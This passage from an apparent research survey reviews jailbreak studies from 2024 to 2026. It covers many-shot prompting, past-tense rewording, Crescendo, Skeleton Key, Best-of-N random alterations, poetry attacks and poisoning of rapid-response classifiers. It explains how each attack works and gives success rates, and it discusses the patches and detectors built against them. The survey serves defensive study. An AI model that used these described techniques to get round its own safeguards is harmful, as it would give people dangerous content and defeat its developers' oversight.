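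Anthropic said its approach involved both classifying and modifying prompts, but the drop from 61% to 2% came from the warnings alone. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the figure doesn't measure how well the warnings would work against an attacker who knew about them and adapted the examples to them. Anil and colleagues did not measure false positives and recommended that future work do so.

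A classifier would have to recognize more than the usual conversation layout. Swapping the user and assistant labels, translating the dialogue or using "Question" and "Answer" as labels changed the intercept of the power law but hardly changed its exponent. If anything, these changes made the attack stronger, possibly because the new layouts looked less like the conversations in the model's safety training. The examples also didn't have to match the topic of the final request. Examples about discrimination alone failed to draw out deceptive content, but a mixture of several other topics succeeded.

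Limiting the context window would have stopped the attack completely, but it would also have taken away the long prompts that customers wanted. Anthropic instead added some unspecified mitigations to its own systems. It also briefed other AI developers confidentially, which let them prepare patches before the method was public, an opportunity OpenAI did not have with DAN.

### Meta's patch and the 2025 study

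Meta reported a much better result in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* in July 2024. It fine-tuned its models on examples of safe responses to prompts full of unsafe demonstrations. Meta said this effectively neutralized even attacks with 256 examples, with little or no effect on false positives. The company did not publish an exponent. It tested the models on its own private benchmarks, and the comparisons it published were for its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

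Nine months later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reported that the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, was still vulnerable. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study. With 48 examples, the model insulted users in 96% of tests and answered up to 44% of harmful questions. Meta's patch may have worked less well on a small model, since Meta found that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data. Meta's training data may also have lacked insults in reply to harmless questions.

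Ackerman and Panickssery tried two patches. They stripped the user's text of the special tokens that mark whose turn it is, so the attacker had to invent substitutes. They also fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of attacks followed by a proper answer, ordinary conversations and harmless number puzzles. Half of the attacks used invented turn markers.

The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified replies as inappropriate when the researchers used the longest attack they could. That was 28 examples for the third set of questions and 48 for the others.

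| Test questions | Source used in training? | No patch | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first set | Yes | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful, second set | No | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful, third set | No | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless, with insulting replies | Yes | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, differed by at most three percentage points except on insults with the markers removed, where it counted 54%.

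On three of the four sets, fine-tuning also stopped the loss from falling as the number of examples in the prompt grew, which Anil and colleagues had failed to achieve. On the first set of harmful questions, the loss still fell, and the researchers estimated that jailbreaks would begin to work again at about 256 examples.

The training did little damage to other abilities. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and was just as good at learning a new task, labeling digits as odd or even, from examples in the prompt. The second result is evidence against the worry that a patch must weaken in-context learning, although it comes from a single task. The judges preferred the original model's replies in ordinary long conversations, apparently because of their style.

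### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the length of the training attacks. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so they measured whether a patch works on attacks three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 65 examples and tested on no more than 48. Their model had already seen nearly every attack length in the test, so a flat curve over that range is not evidence that it would stay flat at 500 examples.

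The researchers believed that the invented turn markers in the training data made the fine-tuning work, because without them the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. Since the markers changed from prompt to prompt, the model could not rely on one familiar layout to recognize the attack.

The models differed too. Anil and colleagues found steeper curves in larger models, so an 8-billion-parameter model's curve may be easier to flatten. Ackerman and Panickssery also suspected that removing the markers helped partly because the model could not make sense of the substitutes, a limitation that a stronger model would not share.

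Both studies measured loss, but Anil and colleagues summed it over the whole answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery averaged it per token. Only Ackerman and Panickssery also had judges read the fine-tuned model's replies. Anil and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a higher intercept, so they might have refused most requests at 30 examples even though the exponent had not changed.

Both studies included tests that went slightly beyond the training data. The 2024 tests used longer attacks, and the 2025 tests included two sets of questions from sources not used in training. The second and third rows of the table are therefore evidence of patch transfer at the third level, where the technique is the same but the text is new. Neither study tested its fine-tuned models on many-shot prompts combined with another jailbreak, or against an attacker who adapted to the patch.

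Ackerman and Panickssery said they could not test longer attacks because the model's context window was 8,192 tokens. The next study used Llama 3.1 models with up to 128,000 tokens, four times the length at which the two researchers expected jailbreaks to return.

### Long prompts without harmful examples

A patch that teaches a model to ignore harmful examples does not help if the attack works without them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama and Qwen models with 50 harmful requests and several kinds of filler. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless text and one exchange repeated many times. Prompt length mattered more than the number of examples.

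The researchers also compared Llama 3.1 8B with its base model, the version before Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The base model's behavior fit Anil and colleagues' explanation, since harmful examples made it more likely to comply and harmless ones had little effect. Meta's training made the model more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones, so the patch apparently worked against the form of the attack that Anthropic had published but not against a close variant.

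Most of the prompts, including those in the comparisons of filler, also contained a role-play instruction, so the filler was not solely responsible for the jailbreaks. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to the maximum length. The success rate peaked in fairly short prompts, fell, and rose again near the limit, a pattern that a single power law cannot describe. Long prompts may weaken refusals in some way unrelated to learning from examples.

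Later tests found similar gaps in newer models. In November 2025, *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues) reported that adding long stretches of harmless text to prompts raised jailbreak success rates on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models. For a fixed amount of computing, lengthening the prompt could help an attacker more than trying again.

The original form of the attack seems to have mostly stopped working on OpenAI's models. In a test of patching methods published in late 2024, many-shot prompts never succeeded on GPT-4o. OpenAI may have acted on Anthropic's warning, or its own training may have produced the same result without it. In April 2026, *Involuntary In-Context Learning* reported that a few harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form never worked on GPT-5.4, while the same content presented as a different kind of task succeeded 58% of the time.

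The GPT-5.4 test used short prompts, so it provides little evidence about prompts with hundreds of examples. A success rate of zero also doesn't show which part of the power law a developer has changed. Longer prompts will not bring the attack back if the exponent is now close to zero, but if only the intercept has risen, the attack may return at lengths that nobody has tested.

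## Rewording, long conversations and repeated tries, 2024

Many-shot jailbreaking needed a prompt as long as a short book. Other attacks published in 2024 used only ordinary sentences, and they worked on models that had stopped earlier jailbreaks.

### Asking in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did the same thing in the past. They sent up to 20 versions of each question to a model and counted the request as a success if GPT-4 judged any of the replies harmful.

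GPT-4o answered 1% of the requests when the researchers asked directly. Rewording each request once in the past tense raised this to 57%, and trying 20 past-tense versions raised it to 88%. The rate began to level off after about ten tries. GPT-4o must have resisted some requests much more firmly than others, because nearly all would have succeeded within five tries if each try had a 57% chance of success. The attack did worst on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because such requests contain telltale words in any tense.

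| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 tries | Future tense, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

These rates are probably somewhat high. GPT-4o's past-tense rate was 65% under a second judge that required specific harmful details. The answers from o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it replies, were also often too general to help an attacker.

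R2D2 is a research model whose developers had used adversarial training against GCG suffixes. That training gave it almost no protection against a change of tense. GPT-4o also resisted suffixes much better than past-tense questions. By the second judge's count, suffixes computed on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense questions succeeded on 47% and 65%, respectively.

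The future tense worked less well on every model, and hardly at all on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. They also cited research in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages. They guessed, but did not test, that a model represents the same sentence in two languages in nearly the same way but represents past and present differently.

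### Patching the past tense

The researchers then tried to patch GPT-3.5 Turbo themselves through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They produced 394 past-tense versions of half of the 100 requests and paired each version with a refusal. They mixed these pairs with different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the resulting models on the other half of the requests. They measured false positives with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

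| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success, 20 tries | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack on requests the model had not seen in training, which is patch transfer at the third of the four levels. How many harmless requests the model refused depended on the amount of ordinary conversation in the training mix. The 2% mix contained about 19,000 ordinary conversations and the 5% mix about 7,500, and the model trained on the 5% mix refused more than three times as many harmless requests. The researchers chose borderline requests for this test, so people with everyday questions would get fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

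The gap was therefore fairly easy to close once someone had pointed it out. The experiment doesn't show whether the patch also worked against other rewordings, because the researchers did not try the future tense or any other rewording on the patched models.

### Crescendo

A past-tense question was sometimes the last step of a longer attack called Crescendo. Microsoft researchers published Crescendo on April 2, 2024, according to SC Media's *Microsoft's 'AI Watchdog' defends against new LLM jailbreak method*. Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking the same day. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a Crescendo attacker opening with a harmless question and moving toward the forbidden request in small steps. Each step refers to something the chatbot has just written, so the attacker never has to state the request outright.

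An experiment on Llama 2 shows why this works. Whether the model refused a request for the same paragraph depended on how the user phrased the last message and what had come before it. The conversation moved in three messages from swearing in general to one swear word and then to a paragraph containing it. The researchers measured how likely the model was to begin its last reply with "Sure" rather than "I", the usual start of its refusals. The probability was 99.9% after the whole conversation, 17.3% without the first message, and less than 1% if the last message named the word instead of calling it "it".

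The researchers also built a program in which GPT-4 conducts the conversation with the target model. If the target refuses a message, the program deletes both the message and the refusal from the conversation and tries another message. On 50 harmful tasks, 56.2% of the conversations succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Google's Gemini Pro. With ten conversations per task, at least one succeeded on 98% of the tasks for GPT-4 and on all of them for Gemini Pro. PAIR, an earlier automated attack, succeeded in 40% of its runs against GPT-4 and 33% against Gemini Pro.

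Microsoft described its response in a blog post on April 11. It had told other AI vendors about the technique so they could protect their systems, and it had updated its Copilot assistants. Microsoft's input filters had checked each message separately, and no single message in a Crescendo attack looks harmful. The company began passing the whole conversation to the filters. This alone made the attack much less effective, even though the detectors had not changed. Microsoft also added a separate AI system, trained on examples of attacks, to detect harmful inputs and outputs.

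Because this patch filters the whole conversation, it might also catch other attacks spread over several messages that a list of known conversations would miss. But Microsoft published no success or false-positive rates, and did not say what the other vendors had changed.

Checking the output can also help, because the filter doesn't have to detect the jailbreak technique. When the researchers tried ten tasks by hand on Google's Gemini service, its output filter was triggered on two after Gemini Pro had complied.

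### Skeleton Key

Microsoft published a second jailbreak, Skeleton Key, on June 26, 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs*. The attacker asks the chatbot to add to its rules rather than abandon them. Under the new rule, the chatbot answers every request but puts a warning before anything harmful. Once the chatbot agrees, the attacker can make forbidden requests directly.

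Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* lists seven models on which the attack worked in April and May 2024, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus. The attack failed on GPT-4 unless the new rule was in the system prompt, which users of most chat products cannot edit. Microsoft told the affected companies about the attack before publication. It also updated Copilot and used its Prompt Shields filter to block the attack on models it hosts for customers, but again gave no figures.

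The idea resembled the "filter improvement mode" and "developer mode" prompts of 2022 and 2023. It still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo in spring 2024, after OpenAI's November 2023 change had stopped most old role-plays.

### People against tested defences

By mid-2024, researchers had built defences that reduced the success of automated attacks to nearly zero. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested four of them on Llama 3 8B. None had been designed to stop one particular attack. Experienced testers talked to each model through a chat window and had 30 minutes per attempt. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests. Another person and then GPT-4o checked the successes.

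The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on the three openly available defences. They counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. The human testers' success rate was still 20 to 65 percentage points higher. The fourth defence was Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan. Its developers had reported that no automated attack succeeded, but the testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

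Automated tests also ranked the defences wrongly. Cygnet had resisted them better than circuit breakers, a related open defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text, but the human testers broke Cygnet more often.

Nearly 92% of the successful attacks took more than one message, but this doesn't prove that they succeeded because the conversations were long. The testers could also choose any tactic and learn from each reply, and nobody tried limiting them to one message. Li and colleagues urged caution in comparing people with programs.

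*Circuit breakers* had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) later tested the defence with automated Crescendo attacks instead of human testers, and reported that 54.2% succeeded. The true figure may be lower, because the program that scored the replies sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. Even so, the protection against single-message attacks transferred poorly to attacks spread over several messages.

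### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that takes a harmful request, scrambles some letters, changes capitals at random and adds typing errors, while keeping the request readable. It sends the result to the chatbot and repeats with new random changes until a reply is harmful or the program has made N tries. Random typing errors had already made old role-plays work again on GPT-3.5, but this method needed no role-play, clever rewording or conversation.

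With 10,000 tries for each of 159 requests, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Against a model defended with circuit breakers, it succeeded on 52%. A single try with the unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none for Gemini. A hundred tries were enough for 50% of the requests on GPT-4o, at a cost of about $9, and for 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

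Part of the effect comes from repetition, since a chatbot's replies to the same request vary. But on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered requests succeeded 3.5 times as often as 500 identical ones.

The successful prompts had little in common. The researchers found no significant link between the alterations and the content of a request, and the models could not distinguish successful prompts from failed ones. Most of the prompts were also unreliable. When the researchers sent successful prompts again, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer 24% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46%. Blocking every string that had worked would gain a developer almost nothing, because the next random string is about as likely to work. A filter for scrambled text might do better, but the study did not test one.

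The attack also made older techniques more useful. Many-shot prompts alone succeeded on only 6.3% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding them to the random alterations cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

### What the exponent means for a patch

The success rate (ASR) rose with the number of tries N roughly according to this formula:

−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

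The left side is zero when every request succeeds. The number a sets the success rate on the first try, and b sets how quickly the rate rises after that. The formula is a power law like the one for many-shot prompts, but N here counts separate messages rather than examples within one prompt. This gives a company a chance to notice the attack and ban the account.

Suppose that a = 3 and b = 0.3. The first try succeeds on 5% of requests, 100 tries on 47% and 10,000 tries on 83%. The number of tries needed to reach a given success rate is

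N = (a / −log(ASR))^(1/b)

which comes to about 130 for a rate of 50%. If a patch doubles a, the first try succeeds on only 0.25% of requests, which looks like a twentyfold improvement, but the attacker reaches 50% after about 1,300 tries, ten times as many as before. If a patch halves b, the first try still succeeds on 5%, but the attacker needs about 17,500 tries.

Hughes and colleagues found that the value of b was similar for many of the models, but the value of a varied widely. This suggests that the companies' safety work mostly made early tries fail more often and did less to slow the rise in success over repeated tries. The evidence is indirect because the study compared different models, not one model before and after a patch.

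The researchers also used the formula to predict the success rate after 10,000 tries from the first 1,000 tries with text prompts. The average error was 4.4 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

### Where the power law comes from

If a request has a chance p of success on each try, the chance that N tries all fail is (1 − p)^N, as with independent variants of a patched jailbreak. That chance falls exponentially as N grows. The slower power-law decline appears when researchers average over many requests of different difficulty. After 100 tries, a request with p = 10% has almost certainly succeeded, while one with p = 0.1% still has about a 90% chance of having failed every time. The average therefore depends more on the hardest requests as the number of tries grows.

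Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, cites several earlier papers for this explanation, including work by Schaeffer and colleagues from 2025. The exact form depends on how many very hard requests there are. If the number of requests with a given small p is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate after many tries is

∫ (1 − p)^N · p^(b−1) dp ≈ Γ(b) · N^(−b)

up to a constant factor, where Γ(b) is a number that doesn't depend on N. When most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the failure rate, which gives the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted.

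On this account, b describes how difficulty is spread among requests. A patch that makes every request ten times less likely to succeed on each try therefore raises a but leaves b unchanged, and the attacker needs ten times as many tries. To change b, a patch would have to change that spread, for example by making the hardest requests harder still.

Biroli argues that the curve is not a true power law. In his model, the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. The exponent then rises slowly with more tries, so an attacker who makes many tries succeeds more often than a fixed exponent would predict. That would fit the low forecasts in the 2024 study and its curve for GPT-4o, which bent slightly in the attacker's favour.

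Halder and colleagues had reported in 2026 that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth in success. Biroli attributes this to small test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the curve becomes exponential, as it is for a single request.

Biroli fitted his model to results from at most 100 alterations per request, and it predicted the results for 10,000. He tested five small open language models, mostly by adding random noise to their numerical representation of the prompt, though typed alterations gave a similar pattern. It is still unknown whether the same curve describes large commercial chatbots.

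In both versions, every request eventually succeeds. Hughes and colleagues thought this might be true of their attack but said it needed testing with many more tries. A patch could reduce the chance to exactly zero for some requests, though failed tries alone could not prove that it had.

### Later tests

Rewording still worked in late 2025. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Bisconti and colleagues put harmful requests into verse and sent them to 25 models. Poems written by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average, and poems a language model produced from a standard set of requests succeeded about 43% of the time. Users had tried the same trick on ChatGPT's release day, three years earlier.

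The largest recent comparison on long conversations comes from Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models in May 2026, using about 2,000 single prompts on each model and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks across all of them.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
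| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A model's low rate for single prompts was a poor predictor of its rate in conversations. The rate in conversations could be higher or lower, and all three of Amazon's models did better in conversations. The two columns come from different sets of attacks, so the prompts may explain some of the difference. Cisco tested the models without the filters that companies add to their products, and it counted many kinds of harm, including profanity.

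Crescendo was the least successful of the five multi-turn strategies, at 20% on average across the models. Role-play was the most successful, at 30%.

In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline gave success rates of up to 88%. That figure is probably not a success rate for questions about biological weapons, because it matches the May result for Grok, which was not one of the three chatbots and whose score covered many other kinds of request.

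## Experiments in patching from a few examples, November 2024 to 2025

Outsiders who tested the companies' patches could rarely tell which jailbreaks a company had trained on, but researchers who wrote their own patches knew what they had used. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had stopped past-tense questions with 394 training examples. In November 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues tried to patch six kinds of attack after seeing one example of each (*Rapid Response*).

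The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, doubted that anyone would soon build a chatbot that withstands every jailbreak. People had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of their release. The team proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole family each one belongs to. To test how well this could work, they built a public benchmark called RapidResponseBench.

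### Six attacks and their altered forms

Peng and colleagues defended GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They placed a safety classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, in front of each model to filter the user's messages. They ran each attack on one set of 100 harmful requests to produce examples for the defender, on a second set to test the same form of the attack, and on a third to test an altered form.

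| Attack | Form the defender saw | Altered form |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A prompt that a language model rewrote until it worked | Some words translated or misspelled, random characters added |
| ReNeLLM | A request hidden in a table or program for the chatbot to complete | A request hidden in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | A new rule to answer everything with a warning | The same rule and an order to begin with agreement |
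| Many-shot | Many invented exchanges | More invented exchanges |
| Crescendo | A conversation that moves gradually toward the request | The same, with the user's messages encoded |
| Cipher | A request in one of two codes | A request in a third code |

On the four-level scale, the altered forms range from reworded text to new text that uses the same technique, so none of them is a new technique.

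### Five kinds of patch

The researchers compared five ways of using the examples. In the simplest, a language model wrote rules that blocked any prompt containing certain patterns of characters. A second method converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its content and trained a small statistical model to separate jailbreaks from ordinary messages. Two others used Llama Guard 2. One showed it the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it checked a prompt, and the other fine-tuned it on the examples. The fifth added a reminder about harmful requests to the end of the user's message, without changing the filter.

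For each attack, another language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the observed example, and the defender used these too. The imitations reduced the average success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned classifier from 12% to about 1.3%, averaged across familiar and altered forms.

The fine-tuned classifier did best. After one example of each attack, it cut the success rate by 99.6% on the familiar forms and by 93.6% on the altered forms. The text-matching rules cut it by more than 93% on the familiar forms, but they and the small statistical model lost much more of their effect on the altered ones.

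This is probably because a text-matching rule matches particular characters, which a misspelling or a new code removes. Llama Guard 2 had already learned to judge whether a message was harmful before the researchers fine-tuned it, so it could learn to recognize an attack's structure as well as its wording. The added reminder sometimes worked better on altered forms than on familiar ones, perhaps because it acts on the chatbot and does not have to detect anything.

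If every attack worked before the patch and tries are independent, an attacker after it would need about 250 tries on average to succeed with a familiar form, but only about 16 with an altered one.

All five patches made the system refuse more ordinary messages, and the fine-tuned classifier added the fewest refusals. The researchers had adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. They tested false positives on real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection, using only messages that had passed two filters for offensive content. The test therefore provides little evidence about borderline requests, such as a novelist's question about poison. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense patch had caused many refusals of such requests.

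### How hard the altered forms were

The altered attacks were more familiar to the classifier than they look, because it was trained on all six attacks at once. The researchers altered PAIR with translated words, misspellings and random characters, all of which ReNeLLM already used. They altered the Crescendo conversations by encoding them, but the Cipher example also contained encoded text. A real attacker might choose a change that appears in none of the known jailbreaks.

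The researchers also chose the altered forms of the jailbreaks in advance, so even PAIR and Crescendo, which normally adjust to refusals, could not adjust to the updated classifier.

The average reduction across six attacks can be high even if one attack still works. If all six had been equally successful before the patch, five could have dropped to zero while the sixth kept 38% of its original success rate, and the average reduction would still have been 93.6%. Peng and colleagues show the results for each attack only in graphs, but their appendix suggests that some attacks were easier to patch than others.

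Many-shot prompts were probably among the easy jailbreaks to patch. Llama Guard 2 blocked the plain version every time, so the researchers added the same sentence, aimed at the filter, to every invented user message to get past it. The retrained classifier could learn to recognize that sentence, which appeared even more often in the altered form of the attack because that form had more exchanges.

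Cipher and Skeleton Key may have been harder to patch, because the model that wrote the extra examples sometimes imitated them badly. For one Skeleton Key example, it wrote a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency instead of a request for a bomb. Training a classifier to block such a message could cause false positives.

Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer can recognize a harmful answer after sending it. That is easier than stopping the answer before it is sent, because a slow or expensive check can run later. But a developer cannot patch a jailbreak it never notices, and some people try to avoid notice, as the Discord users did when they kept the Anarchy prompts to themselves.

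### Ten months of jailbreaks in order

RapidResponseBench tests a patch only once. *JailbreaksOverTime*, an April 2025 paper by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what happens as jailbreaks change, using jailbreaks and ordinary messages from February to December 2023.

The companies' records are not public for privacy reasons, so the team estimated which jailbreaks people would have used each day. It collected 188 archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, with their vote counts, and found 76 usable prompts. It then drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day. On average, half of the draws imitated casual users by favouring prompts with the most votes, and the other half imitated experienced users by favouring prompts whose votes were rising fastest.

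This produced 3,000 jailbreaks. The team added 900 from Shen and colleagues' collection, after sorting it partly by hand, and inserted a different harmful request into each jailbreak that lacked one. The harmless messages were 19,650 real ones from WildChat. While checking these, they found 54 hidden jailbreaks and relabelled them.

One detector, based on a small Llama model, was trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. For comparison, other detectors were retrained every week, using either correct labels or their own predictions from the previous week.

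| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The stricter column is closer to what a company needs. A service that receives a million harmless messages a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%.

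The detector could improve by learning from its own guesses because jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's detector still recognized most of the following week's slightly different prompts, and training on those prepared it for the next change. When it started with only one week of correctly labelled data, more of the guesses it trained on were wrong. It missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining, even at a looser false-positive rate of 0.3%.

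The error rates are low partly because the test repeated prompts. The 3,000 draws came from only 76 prompts, so each appeared about 40 times on average with a different request inside. When a detector was retrained every week, its training data often already contained the rest of the prompt word for word. Much of the test was therefore at the first level of change, where the attacker sends the same text again. The unchanged detector was also tested on many prompts from its training month, so it probably missed new prompts more often than the 5.5% average suggests.

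### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

The Berkeley team expected its detector to fail on a completely new technique, and tested this with two automated attacks that were absent from the data. One was GCG, the search program behind the computed suffixes of 2023. The other was AutoDAN, a different program from the one of the same name by Zhu and colleagues. The detector missed 0.3% of familiar jailbreaks. Among the new prompts that drew a harmful answer, it missed 86% of those made with GCG and 90% of those made with AutoDAN.

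A second system, which the team called active monitoring, did better by testing what a prompt does instead of how it reads. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the user's request from the text around it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into that text and sends the resulting prompts to a weakly defended model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the text is probably a universal jailbreak.

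Active monitoring, which was not trained on any jailbreaks, caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. On familiar jailbreaks it did worse than the retrained detector, missing 4.1% of the successful ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. The team suggested using it to alert analysts, who could then add the new technique to the detector's training data, though by then at least one user would have received a harmful answer.

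### Attackers who adapt

The Berkeley team assumed that attackers do not adjust to the detector, and Peng and colleagues had in effect assumed the same. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions, using people and programs that adapted to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

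A defence that keeps learning might hold up better, since each successful attack gives the defender an example to learn from. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Self-Evolving Defense*. Their system uses a judge to check each finished conversation for harm. When the judge finds harm, the system writes a general rule about what went wrong. It then adds the relevant rules to the model's instructions in later conversations, without retraining the model.

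The researchers tested the system with AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, two automated attacks that revise their prompts after seeing the defended model's replies.

| Model and attack | No defence | Best of four other defences | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
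| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

Learning helped most on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the least resistant model. On Kimi K3, it beat the best alternative by only two to three percentage points. Learning also lowered DeepSeek's score on a set of harmless but sensitive tasks from 67.3% to 63.1%.

One experiment separated the effect of the early rules from that of continued learning. X-Teaming's overall success rate on GLM-5.2 was 23.4% without a defence, 13.4% when the system stopped learning after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when it continued. The early rules accounted for ten of the fourteen percentage points of improvement, so they also worked on attacks the system had not yet seen. Those attacks still came from the same program, and Le and colleagues expected the rules to work less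 well on attacks very different from earlier ones.

The defence also had no rules when the first attacks arrived. In a run of 100 requests against DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 10 with the defence and 98 without it. The earliest requests were among the 10 that succeeded.

### A filter that a company updates in hours

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described a similar cycle in commercial use. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a safety classifier for chatbots. When staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them, retrain the classifier and test it. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the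 other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

The researchers tested every version of the classifier on threats it had not yet been patched against, which helps show how well patches for some threats work on others. They used the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect classifier and falls with both misses and false positives. On requests disguised in mathematical symbols, the original classifier scored 58.0. Five patches for other threats, including classical Chinese and role-play, raised this to 68.7. The patch for mathematical disguises then raised it to 97.0.

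That last patch also raised the score on a published attack of the same kind from 77.3 to 92.4, although the system had not trained on that attack. Patches therefore transferred well at the third level, where the technique stays the same, but poorly at the fourth, where it is new. The researchers did not test attackers who adapted to the updates. The system handles only single messages or single exchanges.

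The reported hours also leave out some of the delay, because the system needs at least 30 examples of a threat before it can start. Staff can collect examples of a jailbreak technique from their own tests or published research, but when the system finds a new harmful subject in customer traffic, it waits until at least 30 similar conversations have accumulated.

Sangfor keeps the human check partly to stop attackers from slipping misleading examples into the training data. *Rapid Poison* found that attackers could do this to Peng and colleagues' method, making the updated classifier block harmless messages or miss jailbreaks.

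### Can speed replace robustness?

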